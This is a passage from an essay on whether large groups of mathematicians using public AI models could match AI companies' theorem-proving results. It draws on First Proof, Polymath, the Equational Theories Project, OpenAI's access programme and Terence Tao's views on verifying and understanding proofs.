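Buckmaster had planned to tell readers that his and Alpöge's results mattered less than the fact that a mathematician and a model can now do such work in a month. Their project is the example that best supports the resemblance claim. By Buckmaster's account, they worked mainly with Claude and a public OpenAI model. But the month of work followed most of a year of slow preparation, and Alpöge works for Anthropic. They also started from a more promising programme than most open problems have.

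Elliot Glazer's view of the August results supports the claim more directly. He thinks OpenAI mainly made a concerted effort to draw out abilities the public model Sol partly had. If he is right, other people could have made that effort too. In the post that thezvi quotes, Glazer names o3 and Sol as the two big steps in autonomous mathematics and calls everything else "the long arc of scaling". Alpöge's rerun with Claude Fable gives his view some support.

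Many such problems may still be open because few people have seriously tried them. thezvi also quotes a user, neppy, who jokes that when AI solves a problem in their own field, it has only beaten Dan, the one person who seriously tried it in the last decade. A mathematician who gives such a problem to a good model may be making only the second serious attempt at it.

### Evidence against the claim

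First Proof's February round came close to a direct test of what more mathematicians can add. According to Scientific American, groups of amateurs and professional mathematicians spent the week building networks of public models that checked one another for mistakes. Together, the groups solved only one problem beyond the two solved in the organisers' own tests. OpenAI and Google between them solved up to eight, at least partially.

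This is fairly strong evidence that many people with public models could not match the companies that week. It is weaker evidence about how much mathematicians' ideas help, since these groups mainly built harnesses and the article doesn't describe what hints they gave. The test is also old, and by June a public model alone passed five comparable problems, so outsiders may gain more by waiting a few months for a better model than by recruiting colleagues.

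Outsiders who repeat a company's success also know that the problem can be solved. Someone who spent a week on each problem in OpenAI's October run would need 4,000 weeks, but only about 234 if they already knew which problems the model could fully solve. thezvi compares this to computer security, where a weaker model can often find a flaw once someone points it to the right piece of code. He adds that people were also trying Fable and Sol on unsolved problems, where success was rarer.

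Choosing good problems can provide part of this advantage. Leech and colleagues put OpenAI's success rate at 45% in an earlier announcement and 9% in October. The rate probably fell partly because the October list was longer and less selective. Mathematicians who know their fields well might choose problems better than a script that works through a list. They are less needed to find famous problems, since the October release covers 90 of the 500 open problems that AI models rank as most important.

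### Records and experiments that could decide

To test whether people secretly steered the companies' runs, outsiders would need the complete record of a release, including every prompt with its date, every later message from a person, and any restart from an earlier point in a run. The record would also have to cover the failed problems, because staff might have steered only where the model looked promising. Along with the ten summaries of the model's reasoning, OpenAI published statistics on the problems attempted and estimates of compute. The statistics and estimates help outsiders assess the success rate but don't show who intervened or when.

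Testing the resemblance claim requires an experiment on problems with no published solution, because even perfect records from the companies can't show what outsiders would have achieved. Before releasing its next model, a company could give mathematicians a random sample of the problems the model had attempted, without revealing which it had solved. The mathematicians would use public models with the same compute per problem, and both sides would publish all their failures.

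A smaller experiment, which nobody seems to have done yet, could measure what mathematicians' ideas add. Of the 68 Erdős conjectures that Adamczewski and Bloom selected, 51 were still unsolved on 29 October. Five mathematicians could each write one hint per unsolved conjecture, and GPT-6 Astra could make ten runs per hint, with Lean checking the proofs. At the benchmark's limit of $300 per run, the 2,550 runs with hints would cost up to $765,000. The same number of runs without hints would show what repetition alone achieves.

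### How much independent hints could add

A simple example with invented numbers illustrates how such hints might combine. Suppose a problem is closed, meaning that an AI model given only the statement cannot solve it. Each mathematician supplies one hint, which has a 0.05 chance of opening the problem. Once the problem is open, each run of the AI model has a 0.04 chance of solving it.

A mathematician who follows a hint with 100 runs succeeds with probability

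0.05 × (1 − 0.96¹⁰⁰) ≈ 0.049.

The runs almost always succeed if the hint is good, so nearly all the uncertainty lies in the hint. If 20 mathematicians have independent hints, at least one of them succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − 0.049)²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

If all 20 mathematicians have the same hint, the problem opens with probability 0.05, and the 2,000 runs add almost nothing after that. Their chance of solving it is therefore about 5%, barely more than one mathematician would have alone. The next table keeps the total at 2,000 runs per problem and changes only the number of different hints.

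| Different hints | Runs per hint | Chance of solving a closed problem |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 5% |
| 4 | 500 | 19% |
| 20 | 100 | 64% |
| 100 | 20 | 94% |

So in this model, trying many different ideas achieves much more than repeating one idea many times on the same budget. But mathematicians in the same field read the same papers and often share the same expectations. Most experts believed Erdős's unit distance conjecture, so 20 of them might all have given an AI model the same wrong hint, to look for a proof.

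There may also be too few specialists. If only Dan has seriously tried a problem, there won't be 20 well-informed hints for it. The commentator Nate Silver asked what human mathematicians would have achieved with the same resources as the AI companies and strong incentives to concentrate on proofs. thezvi expects little short-term gain unless the mathematicians spend the money on compute, because good mathematicians are scarce, already motivated, and slow to move into a new area. Melanie Matchett Wood was more optimistic about the unit distance problem, but she was imagining a group already assembled with the right mix of expertise.

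A harness could also ask a model for 100 different strategies and run each one. The mathematicians would then add something only if their hints included ideas the model would not have suggested. The experiment on Erdős's problems could test this by adding a third set of runs with hints written by a model. If the invented numbers were right, about four of the mathematicians' 255 hints would lead to a proof, so even a modest trial could detect a large advantage.

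The model also predicts that people would have to check many proofs. For 100 problems, 20 mathematicians with 100 runs each would produce 200,000 attempts. On average, about 400 of these would be correct, spread over 64 problems if the hints are independent but only five if they are all the same. If every failed run returns a wrong proof and an automatic verifier accepts 5% of those, people would have to read about 10,000 wrong proofs along with the 400 correct ones. At $1,000 per proof, the reading would cost slightly more than all the runs at $50 each.

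Checking proofs in Lean would remove most of this reading. Without Lean, adding mathematicians could take more expert time than their ideas save. After First Proof's February round, Daniel Litt told Scientific American that the models had also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage".

### Polymath and the Equational Theories Project

Mathematicians tried working in large groups long before language models could help. In 2009 Timothy Gowers invited readers of his blog to solve a problem together by posting small ideas as comments, which began the Polymath projects. The first project sought a more elementary proof of a known theorem about a high-dimensional version of noughts and crosses. The theorem states that if the dimension is high enough, any set containing a fixed share of the squares must include a complete line. More than 40 people contributed, and in March, within weeks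 of the start, Gowers announced that they had probably found such a proof.

A later Polymath project began from Yitang Zhang's 2013 proof that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 70 million. The group improved separate parts of his argument and reduced this number to 4,680. James Maynard then found a different method that gave 600, and the group used it to reach 246. Terence Tao, who was in the group, had found much the same method independently.

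This fits the hints model in two ways. Many people improved one approach quickly, but further large progress needed a new idea. Two mathematicians then had that idea at about the same time, so their hints were not independent.

The Equational Theories Project, which Tao started in 2024, divided its work much more finely. For every ordered pair of laws from a list of 4,694 simple algebraic laws, it asked whether the first implies the second. For example, the commutative law doesn't imply the associative law, because the average of two numbers is the same in either order, but averaging three numbers two at a time gives a result that depends on which pair comes first. The project settled all 22,028,942 questions with human and automated proofs, all checked in Lean.

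People could contribute without having to be trusted because Lean checked their proofs, and each small question could be settled separately. The project relied mostly on conventional automated methods and only a little on language models, so it provides little evidence about how to direct the models. A famous conjecture is also much harder to divide, because nobody knows in advance which pieces its proof needs.

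The public check of Masullo's attempted proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a closer example because about ninety people used coding agents. According to McBurnett, they examined the argument faster and in more depth than any journal could. But Masullo had already written 940 pages, which the group could divide among its members. Their success is good evidence that many people with models can check a long argument, but much weaker evidence that they can find one.

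Tao expects projects on this scale to become common. Willison (2026) quotes an IEEE Spectrum article on what Tao calls "big mathematics", in which large, decentralised groups of people and machines work together. McBurnett compares the change to physics, where a single experiment can have thousands of authors.

### OpenAI's free access programme

OpenAI's programme for academic researchers could test, on a large scale, what happens when many experts get good models. The company planned to give 100,000 scientists, mathematicians and engineers free access through 2027, starting with 10,000. It later reported more than 13,000 applications, for up to 65,000 people including collaborators, and said it would choose the first group by lottery.

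According to 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), 20,000 researchers in 33 countries had joined by November. In *Broadening access to AI for scientists*, OpenAI then raised the target to 200,000 and announced 50,000 new grants, each covering a researcher and up to two collaborators.

The programme has apparently not yet led to a theorem like those in the company's own releases. The launch announcement mentions that Barna Saha, Yinzhan Xu and Christopher Ye used GPT-5.5 Pro to prove a limit on how fast computers can solve certain geometry problems, but they did so before the programme began. OpenAI also lists a paper by the three among work inspired by its unit distance disproof, so an internal model may have contributed to their starting point.

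That paper is about finding the two points furthest apart in a large set. It shows that no method is much faster than comparing all pairs if a strong form of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true. OpenAI's October refutation of the ordinary hypothesis also refutes the strong form, so the paper no longer establishes this limit.

Participants mostly use the models for other kinds of work. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million scientific messages from 1,819 participants in seven fields. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages. An automatic classifier sorted the messages by task, and 智东西 gives its figures for those about developing research ideas:

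| What the scientist does | Share of messages about ideas |
|---|---|
| Supplies a specific question for the model to work on | about 35% |
| Asks the model to refine an existing idea | about 36% |
| Asks the model to propose a research question | about 23% |
| Something else | about 6% |

So scientists usually supply the question or idea, though nearly a quarter of these messages ask the model for one. Liao and colleagues also found that scientists follow up on about a third of their requests, and more often when the task needs greater expertise. These follow-ups are a form of steering, but the study covers all the sciences and doesn't measure whether the steering led to better results.

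Few researchers seem to use models as the resemblance claim would require, for example by starting 100 runs on an open conjecture. According to OpenAI, about 1.3 million people a week use ChatGPT for advanced science and mathematics, sending about 8.4 million messages, or six to seven each. Even among the heaviest users in each field, only about 7% of requests are for tasks that would take a person four hours or more.

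EconoTimes' *OpenAI pilot participants estimate AI nearly halves research time* (2026) reports on a survey of 251 participants, who estimated that the same work would have taken nearly twice as long without AI. That saving would be valuable if real, but users can easily misjudge how long work would have taken, and reading and writing faster would not necessarily let them prove a hard theorem they otherwise couldn't. Nearly half of those surveyed also had trouble checking the model's output, according to 智东西.

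### Tao on finding and understanding proofs

Tao argues that mathematicians should shift their effort away from finding proofs. In his lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, which he turned into the essay *Mathematics in the age of AI*, he asks what the community should value if AI tools can soon do a reasonable share of research. He takes this as an assumption and doesn't argue that it will happen.

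Tao argues that solving as many open problems as possible is not an adequate goal by itself. It rewards wrong proofs, so someone must verify them. Nobody may understand a verified proof, so someone must also explain it. Other mathematicians then have to digest the result and accept it as useful. Finally, they work it into the standard theory taught in textbooks. Tao considers this last stage the slowest and most valuable, and points out that AI tools learned from the theories it produced.

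AI speeds up these stages unevenly. Tao expects unverified proofs to accumulate first, then verified proofs without readable explanations, then readable papers without referees. He calls this a move from "proof scarcity" to "proof abundance". By August the website for Erdős's problems already had dozens of AI-generated proofs, and no expert had volunteered to check a substantial number of them. Some of the people who submitted proofs said they weren't qualified to check them.

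Better writing by models would help only partly. Tao thinks a proof can be too polished, because a human author's awkward remarks and unusually careful lemmas show readers where the difficulty lies. An AI-written proof may present its hardest step as smoothly as a routine one. As a young man, Tao filled a difficult paper by Jean Bourgain with frustrated notes, and he says the struggle taught him how Bourgain thought.

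He therefore wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first and more for explaining, refereeing and organising results. His rule of thumb is that authors should publish a result only if they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it, with proper attribution. By this standard, Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis was incomplete when he released it, although Lean had checked every step.

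The rule would also limit how much a large group of mathematicians using models could publish. In the hints model, 20 people solve 64 problems, or about three each. Learning three major proofs well enough to teach them could take each person much longer than writing the hints. Tao also calls for places to publish negative and partial results, which would make it easier to learn how many attempts failed.

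### Whether experts can keep up

Dana Moshkovitz needed several weeks of nearly full-time work, and help from other leading experts, to understand the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. If each of the 372 problems in OpenAI's October release needed two specialists for a month, the whole release would take 62 years of expert work. OpenAI produced it within six weeks of starting to train the model. Many of the results are probably easier than the Unique Games proof, but even a tenth of this effort would be about six years of work.

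On 15 October the Simons Foundation announced that it, OpenAI and Anthropic would commit $15 million in funding and resources to support mathematicians who evaluate AI-produced research (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research*, 2026). Spread over 62 years of work, that is about $240,000 a year, enough to pay an expert. The number of people who know the relevant field is a harder limit than money, since a specialist in fluids can't quickly take over a proof in complexity theory.

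Some of these people may not want the work. *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the Fields Medallists' September statement criticises the "mass production" of AI-generated proofs and defends human understanding as a central aim of mathematics. Tao signed it, though he had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video a few months earlier. A group of mathematicians also launched an Association for Human Mathematics that month. It will be harder to recruit thousands of people to direct models, or to explain what the models find, if many of them object to using AI this way at all.

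Models can take over part of the explaining. Pavel Etingof, a mathematician at MIT who also consults for Anthropic, and his colleague Slava Gerovitch write that frontier models are already very good at finding errors and gaps in the literature. In the essay that McBurnett quotes, they imagine AI agents making a vast library of machine-made mathematics readable, with mathematicians interpreting it. Tao calls the models' record on exposition "decidedly mixed", but expects it to improve considerably. The guides to the Riemann proof support both views. People produced them within days with help from models, but none was a complete proof in ordinary prose.
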